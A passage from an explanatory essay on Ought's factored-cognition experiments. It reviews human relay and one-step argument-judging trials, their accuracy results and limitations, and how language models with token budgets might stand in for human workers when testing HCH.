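Ought also came to doubt that time was the right thing to limit. The ninety-second limit forced people to divide the questions, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting each workspace to around 400 characters of input and output, or about 70 words. It based this judgment on a handful of sessions and did not compare the two kinds of limit. The security argument also supports capping what a node reads and setting T separately, but for a different reason.

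To fit more interesting questions into an hour, Ought added "oracles", people with unlimited time and full background information who answered some subquestions directly. They were meant for subquestions that were clearly divisible, where working through the steps would teach little. This saves a lot of time, but the experiment then tests only the parts of the tree that oracles don't answer. If the organisers give an oracle a subquestion that they wrongly believe is easy to divide, the experiment won't reveal their mistake.

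### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from having people divide problems themselves to having them evaluate experts' work. In one design, a judge had to answer a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters, so the judge never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and for each one a new judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and their locations in the text. Together, more than 60 people worked on these experiments for over 150 hours a week, three times the relay players' total hours.

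*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports results from a simpler version without questions. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert built the best case for the claim from quotes and subclaims, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was. At least four people judged each step, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole argument. The next table shows the results with no argument (depth 0), with quotes only (depth 1), and with subclaims that each had their own quotes (depth 2).

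| Depth | Evidence a judge could see | Steps per argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 400 characters | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | up to 600 characters | 4.2 on average | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only a claim were guessing, as intended, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The arguments raised accuracy only modestly. The difference between depth 1 and depth 2 could be due to chance, since the standard error on each figure is almost 7 percentage points. A tree of judgments may therefore be no better than a single judgment about a few quotes, at least on claims this simple.

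Even these figures are optimistic, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. At depth 2, Ought took an estimate near the bottom of the range for each step and accepted the argument if all of these estimates were above 23%. If it had taken the median and required more than 75%, accuracy would have been 55%, and 40% of the accepted claims would have been false.

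The mistakes give a better idea of whether more time would have helped. In one argument, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These fit the claim but don't show that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge with more time might have noticed the gap, or might have reread the same few lines and still missed it.

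More time could hardly have helped with another false claim, that a film was about a group of high-school activists, because the quotes didn't show the activists' ages. In them, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, one a college graduate. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into the 200 characters allowed for rebuttals.

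Ought examined nine false claims that got through under one of its rules. It thought judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight cases, and the steps had been too complex in eight. Its remedy for complex steps is to divide them further. But if every step has to pass, a longer argument needs more reliable judges. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with 4.2 steps passes 64% of the time, and one with 20 steps only 12% of the time. Judges would have to accept about 98% of sound steps for the 20-step claim to pass 64% of the time.

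Judges disagreed widely about the same step, more than Ought had expected. Copies of one person would presumably disagree less, but they might still share these judges' tendency to believe what they read. On most steps the average estimate was above 50%, including steps whose conclusions the experts considered false. Ought could partly correct this by taking a low estimate instead of the average, but it then rejected more true claims.

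Other features of the trial limit what we can learn from it about HCH. The experts were Ought employees who knew the trial's purpose and picked claims that suited a two-level argument. Many judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded those who said it had influenced them. More importantly, the experts had already read the review and found the evidence. Without such experts, the humans in a tree would have to do this themselves, which may be the harder part of the task when the text is long.

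### Language models as stand-ins

Replacing people with language models would make experiments much cheaper. Ought tried this early on with GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very weak by current standards. Its system divided questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" into smaller ones, searched Google for each, and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of a standard set of such questions. This shows that a program can carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show whether dividing the questions was better than asking them whole.

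Ought built a prototype called Affable that stores a person's actions and reuses them when the same situation comes up. Its developer worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Affable could then use the stored actions to evaluate any other expression automatically, including ones that compute powers. This puts the one-step-per-node argument into practice, and here too someone had to know the method beforehand.

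It is less clear what an experiment with models can tell us about people's T. When researchers gave AI agents of 2024 and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks, the agents were ahead after two hours. The people narrowly overtook the best agents when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the point where people catch up has surely moved. But the result shows that extra time can improve a model's results and a person's by different amounts, and anyone who had used those agents to choose T for people would have set it too low.

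A limit on tokens isn't equivalent to a limit on minutes either, because no single rate converts one to the other. If a token is three-quarters of an English word, then at the speeds used earlier, a person with 15 minutes can read about 4,000 tokens (3,000 words) or write about 800 (600 words). A person can also think for ten minutes without writing anything, while a model does much of its longer reasoning by producing text, which uses tokens. A model that accepts 200,000 tokens at once can take in 150,000 words, which a person would need more than twelve hours to read. An experimenter who wants a model call to resemble a 15-minute node therefore has to set separate limits on how much it reads, reasons and writes in reply.

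Those limits don't restrict what the model learned before the experiment. A model uses its training in every call, as a person uses their education at every node, but the training covers far more subjects than any one person has studied. Solutions to many Project Euler problems are on the web, so a model might solve one in a single short call because its training data included the program. An experimenter could mistake this for evidence that short budgets are enough. Saunders's textbook exercise has the same problem, because a current model has probably already learned the subject.

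The problems would have to be new to the model. One could invent a formal system and describe its rules in a manual of 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens. A call limited to 4,000 tokens of input could hold at most a tenth of the manual, one limited to 16,000 less than half, and one limited to 64,000 all of it, with room for notes. If the total number of tokens stayed the same, the experiment would test whether many calls that each contain part of the manual can replace one that contains all of it. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's experiment with coding agents, which varied the money for each phase of a task, comes fairly close to varying the budget per worker. But it kept the same few phases throughout, so it doesn't show what happens when the work is cut into smaller pieces.

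Models are a better stand-in for HCH than Ought's volunteers were in one respect, because calls to the same model are nearly identical workers, whereas the relay mixed strangers of very different ability. But models make different mistakes from people. They don't get bored or rush because a clock is running, so they wouldn't have reproduced the frantic work that turned Ought against its 90-second limit. They may also misread an unusual rule as a more familiar one in call after call, whereas a person new to the subject would have had no familiar rule to confuse it with.

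The four-group test would be affordable with models. If each of the 48 calls per problem reads 4,000 tokens and writes 800, then 58 problems take about 13 million tokens per group. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each group would cost about $130, compared with 464 hours of human work. A few dozen human relays on the same problems could then show whether people slow down in the same way as the models when their turns get shorter.
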